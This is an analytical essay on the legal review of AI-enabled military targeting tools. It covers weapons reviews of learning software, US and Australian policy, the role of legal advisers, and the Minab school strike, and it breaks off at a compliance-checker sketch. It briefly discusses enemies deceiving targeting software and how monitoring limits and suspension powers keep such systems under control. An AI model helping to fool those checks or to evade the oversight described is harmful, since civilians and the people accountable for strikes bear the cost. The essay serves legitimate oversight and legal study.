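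Field reviews are valuable, but they cannot replace the initial review. If the initial review covers only the system as delivered, the force will use learned behaviour in combat before anyone has judged whether it is lawful, which Article 36 exists to prevent. How far field reviews are acceptable therefore depends on the legal risk. A drone that learns to save battery power can wait for its next inspection, because no plausible result would break the rules on attacks, but a tool that learns whom to flag must be reviewed before the force uses what it has learned.

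A simpler answer for decision-support software is to switch off learning in service. The force can still save the field data, use it to train the next version, and test that version before installing it. The software will adapt more slowly, which will matter if the enemy changes tactics every week. But installing a tested version is fairly easy because the software runs in a headquarters or a data centre, not on a missile out of radio contact.

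### Six months of one tool

The table follows the hypothetical flagging tool over six months. At first, the force uses it only to decide where to send drones and sets it to the stricter of the two thresholds.

| Month | Change | Material change? | Change in use or capability? | Whole-life review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Supplier fixes a slow-loading map | No | No | Record it |
| February | Engineers retrain the model on recent data | Only if the errors have changed | Yes, if it performs any differently | Test before installing |
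| March | Staff lower the threshold, and false positives rise from 2% to 5% of 9,800 civilians (196 to 490 people) | Yes, judged by effect | Yes | New legal decision |
| April | Supplier replaces the language model that explains each flag | Unclear without tests | Probably | Test before installing |
| May | Technicians add a feed of phone locations | Probably | Yes | Test, then perhaps a new legal decision |
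| June | Staff take the tool to another country and use its flags to nominate targets | Yes | Yes | New legal decision |

The British test would require up to five further reviews of a single program in half a year, twice as many reviews as Sweden's delegation handles in a full year. The material-change test would require between two and five, depending on the results of the February, April and May tests.

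That dependence is the weak point of the material-change test. Nobody can tell whether February's retraining was material without measuring the new version's errors, so a state that applies the test honestly has to examine every update. In practice, then, Buchan's position and the Australian one differ mainly over whether a lawyer must write a new opinion when the results have not changed, and there seems little reason to require one.

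The language model introduced in April does not flag people, so the tool's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. But if it writes more persuasive explanations than the old one, analysts may reject fewer of the flags wrongly placed on civilians. A test of the software alone would not detect this, so the force would have to repeat the test with analysts.

The March change to the threshold is the easiest to miss because it involves no delivery from a supplier and no new contract, and the only evidence may be a line in a settings log. Lawyers will learn of it only if the original approval named the threshold and required staff to report changes to it.

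Small changes can also add up. Suppose six updates each raise the false positive rate by half a percentage point. Each update adds 49 civilians to the list, which a busy reviewer might well call immaterial, but together they raise the rate from 2% to 5%. Testers should compare every version with the one the lawyers approved, not with the one before it.

### Copeland's three stages and the Australian policy

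The Australian approach divides the work into three stages, which makes it more manageable than "continuous review" sounds. Copeland describes them in the Articles of War article on functional review. In the informative stage, before designers build anything, lawyers tell them what the law will require. In the determinative stage, lawyers use the traditional steps of a weapons review to decide whether the system is lawful. In the governance stage, they monitor whether it remains lawful while the forces use it in armed conflict.

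For the flagging tool, reviewers should insist during the informative stage that the supplier log every threshold change, because adding logging later is expensive. The determinative stage produces the approval and its conditions of use. In the governance stage, reviewers go through the table above and send the March and June entries back for a new determination. Copeland wrote in March 2024 that the Australian forces would try out the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months. No trial results seem to be public.

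The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) requires each AI capability to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it in its present state. The policy covers all AI in the department and the armed forces, from research to decommissioning, and expressly includes the most advanced general models. When a capability moves to a new stage, such as from acquisition into service, the outgoing officer must document its risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before handing over. Officials remain accountable for the decisions they made at earlier stages. The officer must also monitor and report on how staff detect and correct bias and unintended harm.

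The policy's requirement to document handovers removes a common excuse, that the fault arose under somebody else. However, the policy has gaps for decision-support software. Its section on Article 36 tells personnel to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity about AI "in a weapon system". The general duty of lawfulness covers a ranking tool in a headquarters, but the paragraph on legal reviews does not clearly do so. The policy also requires a documented handover only when the officer or stage changes. If a supplier replaces the model while the tool is in service, the same officer stays in charge, so no handover is required. A department could close this gap by treating each new model as a handover, in which the engineer who accepts the update gives its test results to the Accountable Officer.

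### What the US directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the rules for changes in more detail, but for a narrower group of systems. It covers autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons (which engage only targets that an operator has selected) and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system.

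The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers weapons with built-in functions for cueing possible targets to operators and prioritising the ones they have selected, but not a stand-alone tool that recommends targets. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

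Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces field them. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval. This material-change test is easier to apply than Buchan's general formula because it lists what to compare. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems do not need the senior approvals, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement for urgent military need.

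After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers must check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools wherever feasible. This includes changes made through machine learning, whether engineers retrained the system or it learned in service. Testers must also look for new "operating states", which the directive defines so broadly that a threshold value might count as one, and examine how the system behaves in each. Before fielding, officials must confirm that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the use of the weapon. The military departments must also arrange a legal review of intended modifications, and the directive sets no minimum size for these modifications.

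Most of these requirements could apply to targeting software with little rewriting. In the table, the May row shows a change in data inputs, and the June row shows a change in environment and use. But the requirements may not cover a tool that recommends hundreds of targets a day, even though a single drone must meet all of them.

### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum asks agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and to update their procurement within 120 days so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

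The memorandum also contains a rule that would help reviewers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to keep the systems available in wartime, and the memorandum does not link the approval to a legal review. But the official who approves a modification could notify a lawyer. The memorandum does not define "materially", so the argument over how big a change must be to count also applies to these contracts.

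The memorandum followed an earlier one from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 9 January 2026, which asked the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the January memorandum also sought terms under which suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, according to Liang, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. If suppliers' own limits no longer apply, the government's legal review is the main check left, and reviewers have a month to complete it.

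Thirty days is too short for a full weapons review but long enough to rerun a prepared set of tests, so the schedule is workable if the lawyers have done most of their work before the model appears. New code may also start to arrive faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

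In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace of the revision. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in host countries. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such an incident, so that an ally would close its bases to US forces. Two of the letter's six questions mention decision-support systems. Gallego asked how the new directive will prevent friendly fire that results from their targeting recommendations, and which staff deal with the risk they pose to civilians. These questions go beyond the directive's present scope, which may make them the most useful part of the letter.

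Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and none seems to be public. A defence official responded in general terms in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The 2023 text is looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and setting out how officials may approve weapons that engage targets without further human action.

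No revised directive seems to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. It has also disclosed little about which weapons have been through the process under the 2023 version, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the existing review process into law, require systems to record the data and logic they use to select targets, and set up a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang notes that the Senate draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress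 Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust limits into the bill.

### A procedure for updates

A workable procedure would move most of the legal work to the start, when lawyers would approve both the tool and a range within which others may change it. For the flagging tool, the range might look like this.

| Change | Allowed after passing the tests | Needs a new legal decision |
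|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Same kinds of data and same category of target | A new category of target or a new kind of personal data |
| Threshold | Any setting with a false positive rate of 2% or less | Any looser setting |
| Supplier's model | A fixed version that the force has tested | A version that the supplier can alter remotely |
| Data feed | A replacement for an existing feed of the same kind | A new kind of feed, or the loss of an important one |
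| Place and purpose | Those named in the approval | All others |

The people who use the tool need to know the range of conditions the reviewer had in mind. Buchan quotes a passage in which experts at the 2023 meeting on weapons reviews in Sydney noted that this knowledge helps users better tell when a system needs another review and when ordinary legal advice is enough.

Each update would then be run on a fixed set of legal test cases. Lawyers and intelligence staff would write the cases and agree on the right answer to each. The set might include a civilian bus that carried soldiers that morning, a medic who travels with fighters, a police officer with a rifle, and a man who moved house four times because of bombing. It should also include attempts at deception, such as one Buchan mentions, in which an enemy alters a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. For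 some cases, the right answer would be to make no recommendation and send the file to a person.

The test set has to be large. If it contains 100 civilians and a version passes by wrongly flagging no more than four, a version with a 5% false positive rate would still pass about 44% of the time by luck. With 1,000 civilians and a limit of 30, it would pass less than 1% of the time, while a version that stayed at 2% would nearly always pass. Rare but grave errors, such as flagging a hospital, need their own test cases, because an average would hide them.

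The force should withhold the test cases from the supplier, as with its own accuracy tests. A fixed set will still slowly go out of date as the war changes. Testers could keep the old cases to compare versions of the system, and add new ones from recent operations each month.

Some problems will appear only in use, so the approval should also set monitoring limits. In the invented town, the March change raises the number of people flagged from 356 to 670. A rule that staff must report any rise of more than a quarter in a week would catch it at once. Other useful figures to monitor are the share of flags that analysts reject and the share of missing data. If the rejection rate falls, the tool may have improved, or tired analysts may have stopped checking. Occasionally mixing known civilians into the list would help show which.

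The American directive includes the principle that the armed forces should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but this ability is of little use unless a particular person has the authority and the nerve to use it. The need for such a person is more pressing under the June memorandum, which bars suppliers from being able to disable systems that the forces depend on. A company that found a dangerous fault in its model could warn the government but could not switch the model off.

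The person who can suspend the system should not be the commander who wants the targets. An Accountable Officer on the Australian model could fill this role, with a deputy on every shift and a duty to tell the legal advisers. During a suspension, staff can return to the last version that passed. When a security flaw or a new enemy trick makes an untested update urgent, the force could install it immediately but, until the tests are complete, use its output only to decide where analysts should look.

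Finally, each recommendation needs a record of the model version, threshold, prompt, data feeds and their dates, and the people who checked and approved it. The adviser looking at the warehouse entry could then see that the model is eleven days old, that it passed its tests within the approved range, and that the satellite image dates from the previous week. The record would not show that the building holds ammunition, but the adviser could use it to decide what to ask about first.

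Version records matter even more after a version has been used. If testers discover that one version mistook grain stores for ammunition stores, the force can list every target that version recommended, remove those not yet struck and investigate the rest. A Pentagon official reported roughly 340 strikes a day in operations using Maven. At that rate, eleven days with a faulty version could involve about 3,700 strikes. Without version records, investigators would have to re-examine all of them or guess which ones the fault had affected.

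### The medical-device comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration, which must clear many medical devices before sale, already approves some planned software changes in advance. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to accept a "predetermined change control plan" with a manufacturer's application. Under guidance completed in December 2024, the plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new application for each update.

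A company might sell software that finds signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan for updating the software could allow retraining on images from a new camera if error rates stay within agreed limits on a separate set of patients. The plan could not allow changes that turn the product into a test for a different disease, because the modified device must keep its intended use. A military plan should keep that restriction, so the table of permitted changes leaves new places and purposes to the lawyers.

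One reason the comparison with medical software fails is that mistakes in targeting are harder to confirm. A doctor can examine the patient to check whether the software was right. After an air strike, the attacker often cannot learn who was in the building, and may have little wish to. The monitoring limits therefore depend on indirect signs, such as the number of flags, instead of the actual mistakes a hospital could count.

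Unlike patients, armed groups also try to deceive the software. Eye disease looks much the same from year to year, but an armed group that learns what a tool detects will change its behaviour within weeks. A range of permitted changes that was safe when the lawyers approved it may become unsafe even if nobody has altered the system, so a military approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless the reviewers renew it.

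The largest difference is who approves the plan. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, and can refuse an application or act against a product already on sale. A defence ministry that adopted the same method would write the plan, approve it and judge its own compliance. Reviewers outside the chain of command, as in Britain, would reduce this problem if they could also reject a plan and order a force to stop using a version that breached it.

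## What legal advisers do in targeting

Legal advisers in operational headquarters advise commanders on particular attacks. Weapons reviewers approve a tool and the conditions for using it, but they rarely see the strikes that follow. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on how the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol apply and on what to teach the troops about them. The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war.

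The words "when necessary" in Article 82 give governments considerable discretion. The ICRC's guide *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces* notes that some armies may place a lawyer at nearly every level of command, others only in the larger headquarters, and others only in exceptional situations. A state must still create the post, but the article doesn't require a commander to consult a lawyer before each attack, and it gives the lawyer no veto.

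The commander decides whether to attack and is responsible for that decision. The Pentagon takes the same position on AI, and an official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. A commander who follows careful but mistaken advice is in a better position than one who sought no advice, though the advice doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful.

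The ICRC counts the duty to provide legal advisers as customary law, which would bind non-parties such as the United States and Israel. This is less contentious than the customary status of Article 36, since a State Department lawyer said publicly in 1987 that the United States supported the principle. The Pentagon set up a law-of-war programme in 1974, after American soldiers had murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and military lawyers helped to plan the air campaign against Iraq in 1991. Israeli military procedure also has legal advisers check attacks beforehand. Armed groups have no explicit treaty duty to employ lawyers, but not having them does not excuse violations.

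### A planned strike

Suppose planners in the second week of an air campaign want to destroy a radio relay that the enemy's army uses to direct artillery. The relay is on the roof of a six-storey office building.

Other people have done most of the work before a lawyer opens the file. An intelligence analyst nominated the relay, recorded its location and function, and collected the images and intercepted messages that support the entry, which a colleague then checked. Weapons specialists chose a bomb and an aiming point and estimated how many civilians would die. A 230-page American manual from 2016 sets the standards for preparing targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes its warning that careless preparation can, in extreme cases, do the United States strategic damage. The Pentagon was not sure how the manual had ended up online, according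 to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*.

When the proposed target is a communications relay, the legal adviser first checks what evidence shows that the enemy army is using it, and how old that evidence is. If the last intercept is three weeks old, the adviser asks for a newer one, because the army may have since abandoned the relay, which would then no longer be a military objective.

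The rules of engagement come next. These orders tell troops when and how they may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. In this campaign, they might let a colonel approve a strike estimated to kill up to five civilians but require a general's approval if the estimate is higher.

The adviser also checks the no-strike list, which names hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship and other sites that forces must not attack unless the sites have lost their protection. A separate restricted list covers lawful targets that troops may attack only within limits, such as a power station that the commander wants intact after the war. Both lists cover only the places that someone has entered on them.

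The file lists an estimated 14 civilian deaths for a strike at midday and one for a strike at 2 a.m., when the offices are empty. A midday strike already has a problem under Article 57, because destroying the relay fourteen hours later would probably bring much the same advantage and kill far fewer people. The adviser therefore doesn't have to decide whether 14 deaths would be excessive. The adviser says the strike would be lawful at 2 a.m. with the smaller of two suitable bombs, if a drone crew first confirms that the upper floors are dark.

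At the approval meeting, the commander hears from intelligence, operations, weapons and legal staff. If forty targets are on the agenda, the lawyer will discuss the few that raise doubts, and silence on the others will count as agreement. The commander can refuse a lawful strike for political or military reasons. A commander who overrules the lawyer can expect the lawyer to report the objection up the legal chain, but Article 82 does not prevent the strike from going ahead.

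Someone then records the evidence, the estimate, the legal advice with its conditions, and the name of the person who approved the strike. If the bomb kills thirty people, investigators can use the record to find out whether the estimate was wrong, the drone crew skipped the check, or the commander ignored the advice.

The adviser's view of the file is narrower than this account may make it seem.

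| Item in the file | Who settled it | What the adviser can check |
|---|---|---|
| What the building is | Intelligence analysts, days or years earlier | Age and number of the sources, and whether a recent image agrees |
| No match on the no-strike list | The staff who keep the list | Whether anyone has searched the current version |
| Expected civilian deaths | Specialists, using assumptions about who is in the building | Time of day, type of bomb and obvious gaps |
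| Weapon and aiming point | Weapons specialists | Whether a less harmful option was available |
| Targets left off the agenda | Planners, or the software that ranked the candidates | Usually nothing |

The first row matters most. If analysts mistake a clinic for a barracks, the strike will hit the clinic even when every later legal step is correct.

### An urgent strike

Some targets must be struck before there is time for a meeting. US doctrine calls this quicker process dynamic targeting and divides it into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. The lawyer usually joins at the fourth step, targeting, when the staff know where the target is and want permission to strike it.

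The 03:40 warehouse entry is a case of this kind. The duty adviser in the operations centre has ten minutes and spends much of it listening, which leaves time for only a handful of questions. The adviser asks what shows that this is an ammunition store, apart from the label, when someone last looked at it, who lives next door, what would be lost by waiting an hour, and who has the authority to approve the strike. The adviser then replies aloud in a sentence or two, and the record may be a line in a log.

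The most useful question a legal adviser can ask is whether the strike can wait, because the answer determines how much more checking is feasible. If lorries are loading and will be gone by four, the adviser has to work with the present evidence. If the target is a store that has been there for a week, a drone can watch it until morning.

With less time, advisers can't ask even these questions. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet state the standard for judging a commander who decides in under 90 seconds on a recommendation written by AI. Nobody can give considered legal advice on a file in 90 seconds, so the lawyer has to contribute earlier, through standing rules written before the shift starts. One rule might allow an immediate strike on a rocket launcher that is firing from open ground but require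 a call to the adviser if there are houses within 200 metres. Writing such rules is respectable legal work, but the lawyer is then advising on a class of attacks, much as a weapons reviewer does, and someone else decides whether a particular launcher belongs to that class.

### How software changes the adviser's work

Dorsey and Bo treat the targeting cycle as how armed forces carry out the duty of precautions. On that view, verification under Article 57 consists of what analysts, planners and lawyers do at each step. When software identifies and nominates targets, it takes over part of the precautions, even though the lawyer's own step looks the same. Dorsey and Bo write that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight.

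*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a 20-person team from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This was a demonstration rather than a war, and many of the 2,000 were presumably moving information between systems. But some were looking at images of buildings, and any of them might have noticed a playground. Legal advisers depend on these analysts because a lawyer rarely knows more about a building than they do.

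According to the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, more than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven (GZERO Media, 2026). The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She says commanders still make the final decision, but the ability to cross-check is eroding.

Legal advisers who wanted to know why a building was on the target list used to ask the analyst, who could describe the intercept behind the listing and admit to doubts about it. An analyst who has only a label and a score from an AI system can explain less. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, warns that reviewers may come to confirm a model's logic instead of challenging it. Lawyers are as open to automation bias as anyone else, and they usually know less about the software than its operators do.

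One error in the file can also cause others that hide it, which seems the greater danger for a lawyer. Suppose the software has labelled a primary school as a warehouse. The specialists who estimate civilian deaths work from the type of building, so they estimate two deaths, assuming that a warehouse has two people in it during the day. That is below the limit that would send the strike to a general. The building isn't on the no-strike list under its wrong description, and the file reaches the lawyer as a routine strike that a colonel can approve. The same mistake has passed through four checks that look independent. The adviser can catch it only by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on the label, such as a picture taken yesterday at noon.

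Software could also save an adviser several minutes of searching by displaying the date of the newest image beside each target. Whether it can test the legality of a strike or draft the legal advice is a separate question.

### Minutes per target

If ten advisers each work 12 hours and must review 1,000 targets, they have 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes per target. If each adviser spends three of those hours eating, attending meetings and briefing the next shift, the figure falls to 5.4 minutes.

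| Targets a day | Minutes per target with ten advisers | Advisers needed for 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | 21 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 209 |

The first row is the average number of targets that US forces struck each day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. The last is the capacity Manson reports for Maven, and doesn't mean that anyone has struck 5,000 targets in a day. Ten advisers is an assumption, since the Pentagon hasn't said how many lawyers worked on the campaign, and they would be spread over several headquarters. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with perhaps less than four hours before the next strike.

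The average overstates the problem in one respect, because armed forces prepare many targets long before a war and lawyers can review those files without hurry. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* gives the White House's breakdown of the 13,000 targets, which includes 2,000 command centres, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial sites. These three groups make up 38% of the total, and many of the targets in them must have been in American files for years.

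Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 targets have old files that lawyers have already approved, and that rechecking each file takes three minutes. Rechecking them all would use 2,400 minutes and leave 4,800 for the 200 new targets, or 24 minutes each. This looks manageable, and a headquarters could reasonably plan its legal work this way.

Relying on old files works only if they are still accurate. Three minutes is enough to confirm that somebody has looked at a building recently, but not to find out what has happened there since 2013. Old files can therefore be riskier than new ones, because everyone involved has a reason to think the checking is finished.

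### The Iran war and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week. It quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, calling the attack nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Cooper's predecessor, Michael Kurilla, told ABC 17 News that the command had built a system to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with room for more.

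On the first day, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that at least 165 civilians had died. In May, Klare reported more than 170 dead, most of them students.

Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

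Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike. According to Just Security, several outlets have reported that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces probably responsible and traced the mistake to old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images fit this account. In 2013 the school shared a compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's reporting that analysts could not update all the entries before the strikes began, and that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

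The claim about ignored warnings also comes from CNN's anonymous sources, so it is plausible but harder to check.

Over-reliance on AI is the least certain of the three. Just Security reports that the inquiry was considering an AI-assisted targeting system as a possible source of the error, but officials had called this unlikely. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web).

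Even if Palantir is right, the software could still matter. A fusion platform that takes in a ten-year-old entry will display it on the same map as this morning's drone video. If the screen doesn't show which information is old, staff can use stale information much faster than before. The software's engineers would not define this as a fault, but it would give a legal adviser reason to want the date of every source, and a weapons reviewer could have made displaying the date a condition of use.

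Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong because this was the first day of a war that the attacker chose to start. The planners were not under fire, and the United States could have delayed the strike on that compound, or the whole campaign, until analysts had rechecked the target. A defender of the planners could answer that they had thousands of entries to update and that surprise had military value. But images showing the fence had existed for about ten years, and a target beside a building that was once part of the base was an obvious one to check early. On the public evidence, Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument, although the full inquiry could change that.

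That inquiry has moved slowly. The Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a draft report in April, and Central Command then held on to the draft, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* adds that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had published nothing from the inquiry by 26 November.

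The published accounts don't seem to establish whether a legal adviser ever saw the Minab file, how old the approval was or how long anyone spent on it. These are the most important facts in the case for legal review, and the record of the strike ought to contain them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise finds it unclear how much human oversight there was of the AI functions used in Iran.

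### The revised US targeting doctrine

The public edition of American targeting doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 but has not published it. In June, Bloomberg reported on internal documents it had seen, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Under the earlier rules, a human operator starts every action. The new edition describes possible systems in which AI could start some steps itself, under a human supervisor.

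Officials played down the change. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from operations, and a defence official said that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) provides some official confirmation that the doctrine has changed. It announces that the service's targeting doctrine now incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, as well as recent changes to dynamic targeting. However, the same Air Force revision also adds requirements on preventing and responding to civilian harm.

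How much this matters to a legal adviser depends on which steps the software may start, which the summary of Bloomberg's report doesn't specify. If it can only request newer images of a target, lawyers should welcome it. If it can open a new target file, and other programs then match a weapon to the target and estimate the deaths, the adviser may receive a finished proposal that nobody in the headquarters asked for. A human supervisor will have watched the process, but no person will have nominated the target, so the adviser can't ask anyone what made them suspicious of it.

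The new doctrine will reach many headquarters quickly. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command was already using Maven by March, when a policy memo set out plans to give it stable long-term funding.

### Numbers and independence

A headquarters can add lawyers to allow more time for legal review of each target, but recent American policy has moved some military lawyers to other work. From September 2025 the Pentagon authorised about 600 of them to serve as temporary immigration judges and special federal prosecutors (Ioanes 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*). The administration cited a backlog of more than three million cases in the immigration courts.

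Far fewer than 600 may have actually moved. *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) mentions dozens. In June, House Republicans removed a limit on such postings from their version of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted, with bipartisan support, Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal for an investigation by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

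The effect of this on targeting is hard to judge. The services have several thousand uniformed lawyers, but most of them handle courts-martial, contracts and personnel cases. Nobody seems to have published how many of those who left had worked in an operations centre. But there are so few specialists that losing even a small number matters. Giving 1,000 targets half an hour each takes 42 advisers, which is 7% of 600.

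A headquarters can have plenty of lawyers and still lack independent advice if they are reluctant to object. According to the ICRC, advisers in some armed forces answer only to the commander of their headquarters, while in others the defence ministry's legal department also has overall direction. An adviser who answers only to the commander may depend for promotion on the person whose plan they need to criticise. An adviser who also answers to the ministry can raise disagreements there, but ministers can then put pressure on the adviser, so the arrangement protects advisers only if the ministry itself wants candid advice.

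American law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the independent legal advice that military lawyers give to commanders, but it doesn't stop a defense secretary from replacing the most senior of those lawyers. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said that military lawyers should not be "roadblocks" to orders. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered a review of the military legal services. The review's effect on lawyers who work on targeting does not seem to be public.

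Hegseth's complaint has some merit. A lawyer who treats every doubtful case as unlawful gives bad advice, because the rules of engagement are already more cautious than the law, and extra caution from the adviser can stop soldiers from doing things that both the law and their government allow. The remedy is better training and a second opinion. Dismissing the most senior lawyers teaches the junior lawyers who work the night shift that objecting is risky.

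### Restraint or legitimation

The ICRC describes the wartime role of legal advisers as preventive. Jochnick and Normand, by contrast, argued in *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994) that the laws of war had done more to justify violence in war than to limit it. The geographer Craig Jones, who interviewed American and Israeli military lawyers for *The War Lawyers* (2020), describes them as both limiting lethal operations and helping to make them possible.

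Individual examples strongly support the view that lawyers restrain targeting. Moving the strike on the radio relay from midday to 2 a.m. lowers the estimated deaths from 14 to one. Nobody outside the headquarters will hear about the deaths avoided. Outside critics see only the strikes that went ahead with a lawyer's approval, so lawyers look more compliant than they are.

The critics can answer that proportionality has no formula, so a lawyer who wants to approve a strike can nearly always find a respectable argument for it. The adviser also works for the attacking side and hears nothing from the people in the targeted building. And governments answer public criticism by pointing to their lawyers' approval, as they do with weapons reviews.

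Both accounts can be true of the same strike, since the adviser who moved the attack on the relay also gave it legal approval. In practice, the difference between them is how often advice changes a plan. A headquarters could record how many files lawyers sent back and why, and how many strikes staff then altered or dropped. A low figure could mean either that the analysts do excellent work or that the lawyers sign everything. A figure that fell as the number of targets rose would be easier to interpret.

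Advisers' ability to restrain attacks depends more on how much time they have than on their character. To change a plan, an adviser needs minutes to read the file, question something in it, request another image and wait for the answer. Approving a plan takes almost no time, so as the time per target falls from 21 minutes to 7 and then towards one, advisers lose the ability to restrain an attack long before they lose the ability to approve it, and the approval on record will read the same. A force that wants legal advice to have an effect therefore has to cap the number of targets it sends each adviser, or let advisers choose which files to study properly and record the others as unreviewed. Commanders will dislike seeing "unreviewed" in a log that investigators may read, and might provide more time or more lawyers to avoid it.

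## How automated compliance checkers work and how well they do

Ten legal advisers with 1,000 targets to review a day have about seven minutes for each, so a headquarters has good reason to let software sort the files before a lawyer reads them. A compliance checker is a program that tests a proposed attack against legal or operational rules and passes, flags or blocks it. It uses recorded facts about the strike, such as the location, the age of the images and the expected number of deaths. Programmers write its rules, or a model learns them from examples. A simple checker takes about a dozen lines of code.

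```
check(strike):
    if location is on the no-strike list:        return BLOCK
    if location is outside the permitted area:   return BLOCK

    reasons = empty list
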